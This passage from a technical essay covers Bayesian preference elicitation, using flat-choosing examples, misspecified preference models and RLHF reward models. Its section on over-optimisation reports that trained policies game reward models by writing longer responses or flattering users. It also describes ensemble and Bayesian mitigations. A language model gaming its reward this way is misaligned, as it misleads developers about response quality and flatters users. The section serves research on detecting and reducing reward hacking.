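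$$V(p) = \max\Big\{\max_x \mathrm{EU}(x; p),\;\; \max_q \Big[-c(q) + \delta \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, V(p_a)\Big]\Big\}$$

where $c(q)$ is the cost of the question, $p_a$ is the posterior after answer $a$, and $\delta$ is a discount factor for later results. The program stops when recommending now is worth more than asking, so the same equation settles both what to ask and when to stop.

The equation is hard to solve because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Boutilier approximates the value of each type of question with a quadratic function and does the slow computation in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, this took over three hours on a 2002 computer, after which choosing each question took a few hundredths of a second. Boutilier describes the results as preliminary. The program usually asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical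 questions because the approximation was too coarse.

Vendrov and colleagues' film experiment shows that myopia also hurts performance on realistic data. Exhaustive search for the best single question reduced regret the most over the first two questions, but not after that. A variant that considered only the five films with the highest expected utility did best on the first question but needed nine questions to cut regret to a tenth, while most other methods needed six. These results are evidence against choosing each question in isolation. Full planning is not the only remedy, however, since drawing two random users from the posterior involves no planning and needed the fewest questions to cut regret to a tenth.

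### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule compares the best question's EVOI with the penalty for asking it, and is shortsighted in the same way. After "A over B" with $\gamma = 1$, comparing A with C has an EVOI of zero, because A stays ahead of C by 6.15 to 6 even if the person prefers C. Comparing B with C has an EVOI of 0.012 points. If each question carries a penalty of 0.02 points and the program does not repeat questions, it stops here. But it could compare B with C first, then compare A with C only if the person picks B. This plan is worth 0.047 points, and its average penalty is 0.024.

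Another rule is to stop once the expected regret of the current recommendation falls below the penalty for asking one more question. After "A over B", the expected regret is 0.21 points. Expected regret equals the value of learning the weights exactly, and no series of questions can be worth more than that. The rule therefore never stops while a worthwhile series of questions remains, but it may ask too many questions, since real answers rarely reveal the weights exactly.

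#### Expected loss in prenatal testing

Chajewska and colleagues stop when the expected regret falls below a fixed threshold. They use the lottery questions of traditional decision analysis, so for each outcome the program must also choose the lottery's odds from a continuous range. They prove that it needs to consider only the few odds at which two courses of action would be equally good. Similarly, the only first cuts worth considering for the flats are at weights of 3/7, 1/2 and 4/7, where two flats tie.

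The method was tested on the recorded utility functions of 51 pregnant women, with the prior learned from four fifths of them and the rest used for testing. The decision model had 108 outcomes, with utilities from 0 to 1. The ranges in the table cover different ages of the mother.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
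| Average utility loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A handful of questions was therefore usually enough, whereas an interview would take hours. The predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the program tended to ask more questions than necessary. Most questions were also easy, with odds averaging 0.21 away from the woman's point of indifference.

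A stopping rule based on an average can still allow large losses in individual cases. With the looser threshold, one woman lost 0.28, over a quarter of the distance between the best and the worst outcome, even though her expected loss was below the threshold. The simulated patients answered in line with their recorded utilities, so the test did not include mistaken answers.

#### Limiting the chance of a large loss

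*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* addresses that weakness by limiting the probability of a large loss. Its program stops once it estimates at most a 10% chance that the loss exceeds 5%. Otherwise, it stops after $2n$ questions beyond the starting set, where $n$ is the number of options. In simulations with 11 and 15 options, the rule saved between 11% and 36% of these additional questions. Savings were smallest when answers were noisy, because the program needed more evidence. Between 28% and 70% of runs met the 10% condition before reaching the limit. In the rest, the program still made a recommendation, so it has to notify the user that it reached the question limit without meeting the condition.

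Stopping before comparing every pair doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy much. With 15 options there are 105 possible pairs. After comparing 45 of them, ALEC found the best option in 85.9%, 75.2% and 65.2% of runs at three levels of noise, compared with 85.5%, 76.1% and 67.5% after all 105. Updating the ranking after every answer helped most when there were few questions. With eight additional questions and 15 options, it raised the success rate by 4.2 percentage points over a fixed order. These results also come from simulations, and the paper names a test with real people as the main next step.

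### Questions that differ in cost

A program that can ask several types of question has to weigh how much it would learn from each against the effort it takes. Comparing A with B is worth 0.917 utility points with grades and 0.859 without them. If effort is also measured in utility points, grades are worthwhile as long as they add less than 0.058 points of effort.

*QUIVER* instead picks the question with the highest ratio of expected gain to cost. The two rules can disagree. If the plain question costs 0.05 and the graded one 0.06, the plain question has the higher ratio, but the graded one leaves the person better off by 0.048 points. The ratio suits a program that can spend a fixed budget on many small questions, and gain minus cost suits one that will ask only a single question.

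*QUIVER*'s program has a budget of 500 units. Evaluating a new option uses 5 units, a pairwise question uses 1 and an adjustment question uses 1.15. On the hardest test problem, the full program's average regret was 2.82, compared with 3.77 for a version that only evaluated options and 3.90 for versions that used one type of question. However, the full program's average comes from five runs with a standard deviation of 1.4. The versions with one type of question chose their pairs at random, while the full program chose pairs on which the posterior was most divided, so better pairs may explain part of the difference.

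The ratio also mixes units. *QUIVER* measures the gain from a preference question as a reduction in entropy and the gain from an evaluation as a rise in utility. Multiplying all utilities by ten would make evaluations look ten times as valuable relative to questions, even though the decision was the same. EVOI would put both gains on the same scale.

As expected, the share of adjustments among the program's questions fell from 23% to 10% when the penalty for an adjustment rose from one to three times that for a pairwise question. In another test, each adjustment raised the penalty for the next, to imitate fatigue. At the strongest setting, the number of adjustments fell from 99 to 38 and pairwise questions from 60 to 32, while regret rose from 0 to 0.14. The paper suggests that penalizing questions this way could save effort when AI developers collect comparisons of language model outputs.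 But its fatigue model changes only the penalty, and tired people are also likely to answer less accurately.

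## When answers do not come from one fixed utility function

Fatigue is only one way real people depart from the assumed response model. The posterior is trustworthy only if the person has one stable utility function, that function belongs to the family the program assumes, and the person's mistakes follow the response model. Acting on the posterior also requires that an adviser ought to promote what people choose. Each of these premises fails for some people and some questions.

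### Preferences that depend on the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, ran three experiments in which 261 male undergraduates chose between pairs of bets and later priced each bet separately. In every pair, one bet had a higher chance of winning and the other had a larger prize. In an example from Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), the safer bet paid $4 with probability 0.97 and otherwise lost $1, while the riskier bet paid $16 with probability 0.31 and otherwise lost $1.50. Their expected values were nearly equal, at $3.85 and $3.93. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one, so their choices and prices ranked the two bets in opposite orders.

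In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student considered two bets. He could win 400 points with probability 35/36 or 1,600 points with probability 11/36, with small losses otherwise, and each bet was worth about 385 points on average. He chose the safer bet all three times he was asked, but he bid 400 points for it each time and 500, 650 and 550 for the riskier one. If he had a single ranking of the bets, then either all three choices or all three pairs of bids were wrong. Even if his bids were no better than coin flips, independent errors would make all three pairs wrong only one time in eight.

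Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downwards, whereas a choice has no natural starting point, so the size of the prize dominates the price but not the choice. They found the same reversals when they repeated the experiment in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*), including for bets that lose money on average. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks of preferences that change with the method of asking, "in what sense do they exist?"

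People's choices also depend on what else is available. Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that people choose an option more often when a clearly inferior version of it is also available. Flat D, which scores (5, 1), is such a version of flat A. Suppose that D's presence makes A seem one point better to someone with a weight of 0.5 on quiet. With an answer precision of 1, this person picks A from flats A, B and D 72% of the time, while the logistic model predicts 48%. The program will therefore overestimate this person's weight on quiet.

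Some people may have no ranking of certain options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments that found incomplete preferences, and gives the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life without political freedom. Being unable to rank two options is different from valuing them equally. If someone values two flats equally, a large enough improvement to one should settle the choice, but it may not help someone who cannot compare what the flats offer. An "about equal" button records both cases as the same answer.

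Viappiani and Boutilier accept that people often construct preferences while deciding. They call the utility-theoretic view a "methodological convenience" and argue that a recommender still has to find out what people prefer, whether those preferences are constructed or already there. This is a fair defence of asking questions, since someone who has to sign a lease this week needs advice, but it gives less reason to trust the posterior. If people rank options differently when choosing than when pricing them, asking more questions in one format only concentrates the posterior on that format's ranking. Even Wang and colleagues, who call their method preference construction, assume that the person answers according to an "intrinsic preference model".

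In the experiments with bets, the two bets in each pair had nearly equal expected values, so the results do not show that people reverse their preferences when one option is much better. For flats, it is sensible to ask people to choose between flats, since that is the decision they face, and to repeat a few comparisons in another format to see whether the ranking holds.

### A criterion the program leaves out

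Suppose the person has a perfectly stable utility function, but it includes a criterion that the program does not know about. They care about light, with weights of 0.1 on quiet, 0.4 on the commute and 0.5 on light. The quiet flats happen to face a park, so each flat's light score equals its quiet score. The person's utility for these flats is then

$$0.1\,x_{\text{quiet}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{commute}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{quiet}} = 0.6\,x_{\text{quiet}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{commute}}$$

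A program that models only quiet and the commute will receive exactly the same answers as it would from someone with a weight of 0.6 on quiet. It correctly recommends A, which scores 6.2 points, against 6 for C and 4.8 for B.

Two equally bright flats then come onto the market. Flat E has A's scores for quiet and commute, and flat F has B's. The flats differ only in quiet and commute, and the person cares four times as much about the commute, so the weight on quiet should be 0.2. F is better for them by 2.1 points, but the program recommends E, which it estimates is better by 1.4 points.

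More answers about the original flats make this worse. With a flat prior and $\gamma = 1$, the posterior's standard deviation falls from about 0.04 after 20 independent answers comparing A with B to 0.018 after 100, so the program becomes nearly certain that E is better than F.

To see why, let $\bar D(w)$ be the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real answer probabilities and those that the model predicts at weights $w$, taken over the questions asked. After $n$ answers, the relative probability of two candidates is approximately

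$$\log\frac{p(w \mid \text{answers})}{p(w' \mid \text{answers})} \approx \log\frac{p(w)}{p(w')} + n\big[\bar D(w') - \bar D(w)\big]$$

The bracket is the difference between the two misfits, so any misfit that both candidates share cancels, however large. The candidate with the smallest average misfit therefore ends up with almost all the probability, even if it predicts badly. For the questions about A and B, the bracket is 2.9 when $w$ is 0.6 and $w'$ is 0.2, so each answer divides the odds of 0.2 against 0.6 by about 18 on average.

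Wang and colleagues argue that the Bayesian method is robust because a biased answer can never exclude the true preference model. That helps with an occasional mistake, but the omitted light tends to bias every later answer in the same direction. The probability of the 0.2 weight never reaches zero, but after ten answers it is too small to have any practical influence.

Checking predictions does not reveal the error either if the program asks only about flats where light and quiet go together, because the model predicts those answers perfectly. The error appears only when the options change, which is also when the person needs new advice.

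### Errors that the response model leaves out

Real answers are often noisier than simulated ones. Wilde and colleagues used a noise level of 0.1 in their main simulations but needed 0.35 for real slider users. They note that users may consider features the robot does not know about, may not follow a linear reward function, or may be unsure. A model with one noise parameter combines all three into a single figure and treats them as independent random error in each answer, although the effect of an unknown feature does not average out.

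Precision can also fall during a session as someone tires. The usual response model ignores how long people take to answer. Someone who takes 20 seconds to choose between two flats probably values them more equally than someone who chooses at once, although an interruption could also explain the delay.

Bias is worse than noise because it moves the centre of the posterior. Suppose a person with a weight of 0.5 slightly favours whichever flat comes first, as if it were worth an extra 1.4 points. If the program always lists A before B, their answers look like those of someone with a weight of 0.6, and the program recommends A when C is better by half a point. Listing the flats in random order requires no model of the bias and makes it cancel on average, leaving only extra noise.

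#### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyze the result of fitting the Bradley-Terry model (the pairwise logistic model) to answers that do not follow it. With enough data, the maximum-likelihood fit is the member of the model family closest to the real choice probabilities, as measured by average Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The Bayesian posterior concentrates around the same fit, because the prior's influence fades as answers accumulate.

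The result depends on which pairs the program asks about. The person who cares about light picks A over B 80% of the time but E over F only 11% of the time. The two-criterion model must predict the same probability for both questions because their listed scores are the same. If half the questions are of each kind, the best compromise is a weight of 0.49 on quiet, which predicts 46% for both. If four fifths of the questions compare A with B, the best compromise is 0.55, even though the person's preferences have not changed. A program that chooses its own questions therefore affects which wrong weight it estimates.

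The spread of the posterior does not show that the model fits poorly. After 100 answers split evenly between the two questions, the model fits much worse than after 100 answers about A and B alone, yet the posterior's standard deviation is smaller (0.014 versus 0.018). The calculation treats answers near 50% as the most informative about the weight, regardless of why they are near 50%.

This kind of misfit does show up in predictions. Pukdee and colleagues constructed two synthetic datasets with the same best-fitting scores, but only one followed the Bradley-Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the target for both datasets. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the dataset that followed the model and 6.6 for the other. With 128 comparisons, the errors were 6.9 and 10.2 points.

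They also prove that the Bradley-Terry model can describe a set of choice probabilities only if the odds for each pair are a ratio of two numbers, one per option. If the odds of choosing A over B are 4 to 1, and B over C are 2 to 1, then under the model the odds of choosing A over C must be 8 to 1. An analyst can check this without knowing any criteria. Context effects that change from pair to pair can make choices fail the check. Choices affected by the omitted light still pass, because each flat has a single utility, and the error is in the formula that calculates that utility from the listed scores.

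### Separating preferences from biases

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a person's biases and preferences cannot both be learned from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$.

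Every reward function fits every behaviour if the observer may choose the planner freely. Three explanations that always work are:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly that, and is perfectly irrational.

Watching the person for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows how the person would act in every situation.

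In the flats example, what the program learns from an answer depends on the planner. Suppose the program considers it equally likely that $\gamma$ is 1 or −1, where −1 describes someone who tends to pick the worse flat. The answer "A over B" then has a probability of one half under every weight, because its probabilities under the two values of $\gamma$ add up to 1. The posterior stays at one third for each weight, and the first answer to any other pairwise question would also leave it unchanged.

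Scientists usually handle such ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The three explanations above add only a few instructions to a description of that behaviour, so they are among the shortest. Reversing both the reward and the planner of a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length, so preferring simpler explanations does not distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

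They also argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest ones because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, it has to explain why anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on a person's estimate) seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part is a conjecture, and if the brain combines stable wants with a few standard shortcuts, the sensible explanation could be about as short as any other. The reversed explanation would still be just as short as the sensible one, so the main difficulty does not depend on the conjecture.

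Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people routinely agree about what others want. People must therefore share assumptions that behaviour does not supply, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Bayesian elicitation already makes several, including that $\gamma$ is positive and that more quiet is never worse. Given the second assumption, the program can test the first by checking whether the person picks A over D, which is worse on both criteria. Without the second assumption, someone who picks A might hate quiet and short commutes and be bad at getting what they want.

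Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more general assumption, resource rationality, which means that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. It predicts which mistakes are likely and gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that, unlike a preference for simplicity, this assumption may avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the related idea that biases were rational in the environment in which humans evolved, but objected that it is extremely hard to apply and confuses human goals with what evolution selected for. A model of a tired person choosing a flat does not need that evolutionary claim, but it still assumes that the person is trying to get what they want, which no observation of their choices could establish.

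### Preferences and values

A program that predicted every choice might still promote the wrong thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as beauty or health, then weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and then makes a decision, which is all that a preference records.

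The reasons behind a preference matter when circumstances change. Two people might both put a weight of 0.8 on a short commute, one because they want to be home for their children's bedtime and the other because their employer punishes lateness. If both move to jobs with flexible hours, the second person's weight should fall, while the first person's may not. Their earlier choices between flats are identical, so no posterior based on those choices can predict this difference.

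A follow-up, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), adds that choices mix values with impulses, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts a career before relationships makes the same choices whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. One reply is to use "laundered" preferences, those a person would have with full information and without bias. Edelman and colleagues answer that somebody still has to decide what counts as full information or bias, and that preferences alone do not settle this.

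They also point out that the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so choosing which to ask about already requires some idea of what people value. With the flats, for example, the program never asked about light because nobody had put it on the list.

The case against preferences is weaker for ordinary decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that a single reward scale can suit narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration off against another. Choosing a flat is often such a task. Edelman and colleagues instead favour structured models that represent what people value and why, but they say these are still mostly theoretical. Such models also carry a risk, because a system that separates a person's values from their mere wants may overrule wants that the person was entitled to have. For a flat, it is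 safer to ask people for their reasons without discounting choices whose reasons seem poor.

### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is a richer model of errors. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), a program infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together from people's actions in a simple simulated world. One of the biases is putting too much weight on immediate rewards. A few actions often fit several explanations, and the model then keeps all of them. In the flats example, such a program could consider the possibility that someone chose A because they wrongly believed it was near a station.

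To account for omitted criteria, the program can give each flat an unknown extra utility that stays the same in every query. Suppose these extras are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Even unlimited comparisons of A with B cannot show how much of A's advantage comes from the extras, so the standard deviation of the weight on quiet stays at about 0.20. The true value of 0.2 is then only two standard deviations from the centre at 0.6. But if the program asks about many flats and light increases with quiet across them, the posterior again concentrates around 0.6, because the extras are not independent of the listed scores.

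Tempered updating limits confidence without saying what is wrong with the model. The program raises each likelihood to a power $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

$$p(w \mid a) \propto p(a \mid w)^{\kappa}\, p(w)$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, the answer "A over B" gives the three weights probabilities of 0.067, 0.388 and 0.545, instead of 0.010, 0.333 and 0.657. With $\kappa = 0.1$, 100 answers count as 10, and the standard deviation in the omitted-light example is 0.057 instead of 0.018, but the posterior is still centred on 0.6. Tempering therefore leaves more time to detect a problem but does not correct it.

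#### Several preference types

Some people may answer from more than one set of weights. Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, model each answer as coming from one of several preference types:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_k \pi_k\, P(A \text{ over } B \mid w_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of answers that come from type $k$, and $w_k$ are that type's weights. The program learns both. It asks questions to find out which type is active and to estimate the weights within a type.

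Suppose someone gives quiet a weight of 0.8 in 60% of their answers, when they are thinking about working from home, and 0.2 in the rest. They pick A over B 60% of the time. A person with a fixed weight of 0.53 would do the same, so this comparison cannot distinguish the two. Comparing A with C can, because the person whose weight varies picks A 53% of the time and the person with the fixed weight picks it 42% of the time.

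In simulations, Dubey and colleagues' method had a regret of 0.282, compared with 0.697 for an earlier method that assumes a single utility function. The simulated decision-makers had several types, so the test favoured their mixture method. When there was only one type, a single-utility method did best. Dubey and colleagues call validation with real decision-makers an important next step.

Once the program has found the types, Dubey and colleagues average utility over them, which in the example gives 5.92 for A, 5.08 for B and 6 for C. The program therefore recommends C, although neither type would rank it first. That is reasonable if the person will work at home some days and commute on others. But the average weights each type by its share of the answers, which may not match how much it should count. If the commuting answers came from one bad morning on a late train, averaging gives a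 passing mood 40% of the influence over the choice of lease.

#### Letting people revise answers

A program can also show people which of their answers seem inconsistent and let them change their minds. There is little direct evidence on how well this works. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which Slovic and Tversky argued for one answer to a decision problem, and some participants then changed theirs. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as evidence that people's judgements depend on what they have recently heard, but it could equally mean that people correct mistakes when someone points them out.

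A revised answer should replace the old one in the likelihood, since counting both would treat one opinion as two pieces of evidence. The program should also prompt people to reconsider some answers that matched its predictions. If it questions only the surprising ones, it will push people towards its current estimates.

Asking for the reason may be the most useful follow-up. If someone says they chose A for the light, they have named the missing criterion, and the program can then ask them to compare a bright, noisy flat with a dark, quiet one.

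## Reward models trained on human feedback

AI developers also train models on pairwise comparisons, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Few people could write down what makes a language model's response good, but most can tell which of two responses they prefer. Christiano and colleagues published an influential version of RLHF in 2017, and it has since become the standard way to train language models to do what users intend.

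### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. Raters see a prompt $x$ with two responses and pick the better one, $y^+$, over the other, $y^-$.
2. Fit a reward model $r_\theta(x, y)$. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss over all $n$ comparisons:

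$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\theta(x, y^+) - r_\theta(x, y^-))}}$$

3. Train the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses. It should earn high rewards without drifting far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before this step:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

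The fraction inside the logarithm in step 2 is the logistic probability of a pairwise answer, with rewards in place of utilities and an answer precision $\gamma$ of 1. The loss is therefore the average negative log-likelihood of the answers. For the answer "A over B" about the flats, the candidate weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have losses of 4.21, 0.69 and 0.01. Minimising the loss selects 0.8, which gives flat A a reward of 7.6, whereas A's posterior expected utility is 6.86. If the weight could take any value from 0 to 1, the loss would be lowest at 1, and A's reward would be 9.

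Developers often train reward models with a small penalty on large parameters. This amounts to finding the peak of a posterior with a Gaussian prior, but it discards the rest of the posterior.

The best policy in step 3 gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy recommends flats A, B and C equally often, and their rewards are the posterior expected utilities 6.86, 4.14 and 6. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy recommends A 67% of the time, B 4% and C 28%. With $\beta = 0.2$, it recommends A 99% of the time. A small $\beta$ therefore makes sense only if the rewards are accurate.

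### How this differs from Bayesian elicitation

| | Bayesian elicitation | Standard reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Known, with a score for each option | Features that a neural network learns |
| Result of learning | A posterior over the weights | One best fit |
| Source of answers | One decision-maker | Many raters, pooled |
| Choice of questions | Each can depend on earlier answers | Mostly made in advance |
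| Options | Usually a fixed list | Any text the policy can write |

The last row makes the others matter more because a policy in training generates huge numbers of responses, including kinds that no rater saw, and moves towards those the reward model overrates.

### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose many flats have normally distributed true utilities with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. A model scores each flat with an independent, normally distributed error, also with standard deviation 1. The program picks the flat with the highest score.

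| Flats searched | Highest score, on average | True utility of that flat, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.20 | 6.60 |
| 100 | 9.55 | 7.77 |
| 10,000 | 11.45 | 8.72 |

No individual score is biased, but a flat is more likely to come first if its error is positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and recommended ["disciplined skepticism"], meaning Bayesian adjustment of the estimates. In the example, half the variance in scores comes from real differences and half from error, so the posterior mean lies halfway between the score and the prior mean of 6. This lowers 9.55 to 7.77, which is exactly right on average.

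The adjustment doesn't change which flat wins here, because it moves every score by the same proportion. It can change the winner when some scores are less reliable than others. A flat that scores 8 with an error standard deviation of 2 has a posterior mean of 6.4, so it should lose to a flat that scores 7.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, which has a posterior mean of 7.2. A reward model's scores tend to be less reliable for responses unlike those in its training data.

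Accepting only changes that appear to help makes the overstatement worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a change that causes harm of size $e$, measured with noise of standard deviation $e$. If the change passes a test that requires a positive measurement, the measurement is too high by $1.53e$ on average, so the change looks like an improvement of about $0.5e$.

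Averaging over a posterior corrects these problems only if the prior and the assumptions about errors are right. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior after selection. If all 100 flats in the example had a true utility of 6, the highest score would average 8.51, and the same adjustment would reduce it only to 7.25.

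A wrong model can do more damage than noise. With only noise, as in the table, the chosen flat still gets better as the search widens. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight line accurately predicts a treatment's effect across the historical data. The line makes the most extreme treatment look best, but that treatment's real effect is zero. Accuracy on past data does not prevent this, because the optimiser moves to the region where the model is wrong.

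### Evidence of over-optimisation

Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when training raises the reward model's score without improving the responses. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against one reward model and used a stronger "gold" model in place of human judgement. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), the two models' scores diverged as training went on. Policies that exploit a reward model typically write longer responses or flatter the user.

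Reward hacking persists in recent tests. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, sampled many responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As this selection moved further from the original policy, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model showed reward hacking, while their Bayesian model's reward stayed in line with a gold reward.

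They also tested whether the models gave higher rewards to longer responses, using pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The ordinary model's rewards correlated with length at 0.488, compared with 0.123 for the Bayesian model. Even 0.123 probably shows some bias, because the better response in each pair is the shorter one.

### Ensembles of reward models

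The most common substitute for a posterior is an ensemble, a group of reward models that developers train from different random starting points, usually on the same comparisons. When the members disagree about a response, its reward is uncertain. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the members in 2024: taking the mean, taking the lowest reward, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special cases or approximations of one formula:

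$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

In the formula, an adversary can shift probability towards low rewards, subject to a penalty proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original distribution. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can shift almost nothing and $\tilde r$ is close to the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest possible reward. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $\tilde r$ is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

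The posterior after "A over B" can play the part of the ensemble. Flat C scores 6 under every rule.

| Rule | Score of flat A | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.86 | A |
| Full formula, β = 1 | 6.20 | A |
| Full formula, β = 0.5 | 5.50 | C |
| Variance penalty, β = 1 | 6.31 | A |
| Variance penalty, β = 0.5 | 5.76 | C |
| Variance penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.39 | C |
| Lowest reward | 3.40 | C |

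With $\beta = 0.1$, the variance penalty gives A a score below 3.4, which is A's utility under the least favourable weight. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's rewards could justify a score that low.

Using the posterior mean is the only one of these rules that follows from maximising expected utility. The objective in step 3 is the average reward minus a penalty that does not depend on the rewards, so averaging it over a posterior replaces each reward with its posterior mean. Bayesian reasoning alone therefore does not justify penalising uncertain rewards. Hahami and colleagues even derive a version of the formula in which uncertainty raises the reward, by treating $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal. The other rules add caution, which a developer may reasonably want if the posterior itself is doubtful.

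Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2024, but noted that members of an ensemble can share the same faults. If the raters tended to prefer longer responses, every member will learn to reward length, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the reward estimates are reliable. Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly: with five members, the estimated variance typically has a relative error of about 71%.

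Comparisons do not fix the zero point of the rewards, so two ensemble members can agree on the probability of every answer but give rewards that differ by a constant 10 points. That difference would look like large uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward uncertainty, therefore adds a penalty that keeps each member's rewards centred on zero.

### Bayesian reward models

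A simple Bayesian reward model keeps most of the language model fixed and treats its internal features $z$ as criteria. The reward is a weighted sum, $\theta^\top z$, with a Gaussian prior on the weights and a Laplace approximation to the posterior. This is the method already described for known criteria, except that nobody chose the features or knows what each one means.

*RewardUQ* compared the Bayesian method with three others: an ensemble of final layers, an ensemble of small adjustments to the whole network, and random removal of features from a single model. It trained them on three sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. A method scored well if it was often confident and right, and seldom confident and wrong. The Bayesian method scored highest in most settings but scored below the ensemble of final layers on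 one training set.

The starting model mattered more than the method for estimating uncertainty. The Bayesian method and the ensemble of final layers did much better when they started from a model already trained as a reward model. This makes sense, because both methods can only reweight the features they are given. *RewardUQ* did not train any policies, so its results do not show which method best prevents over-optimisation. Uncertainty estimates that are accurate for benchmark responses may be too small for the unusual responses a policy finds.

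Duan and colleagues also change the features. Their model represents each response as a list of nonnegative factors, most of them close to zero, and multiplies these by nonnegative weights that all responses share. The priors favour small values, so a factor contributes much only when the data strongly support it. Variational inference approximates the posterior over the factors and weights. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

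| Starting model | Ordinary reward model | Ensemble | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 comparisons | 75.7% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| Skywork 8B, already a reward model | 93.1% | not tested | 93.6% |

The gain was largest for the weakest starting model and almost disappeared for the strongest. It was also larger when training data were scarce or unreliable. With 1,000 comparisons, the Bayesian version of Gemma 2B did as well on RewardBench as the ordinary version with 20,000. These results do not separate the benefit of the posterior from that of the sparse, nonnegative factors, which could reduce the influence of response length even in a model that used a single best-fit estimate instead.

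Duan and colleagues then used the reward model to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model, GPT-4.1, preferred the trained version's responses in 50% of cases and the original's in 22%. Two human experts who judged 50 pairs preferred the trained version 51% to 31% on average, but one preferred the original in 42% of pairs and the other in 20%. The test compared the trained version with the original, not with a model trained using an ordinary reward model, so the results show that the training helped but don't show whether the Bayesian part did.

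### Which comparisons to collect

Developers can also use uncertainty to decide what to ask raters. A common rule is to pick the pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain. If $d$ is the difference between their features and $V$ is the posterior covariance of the weights, the variance of the reward difference is $d^\top V d$. With the Gaussian prior used earlier, this variance is 3.92 for flats A and B and 1 for flats A and C, so a developer following the rule would ask about A and B.

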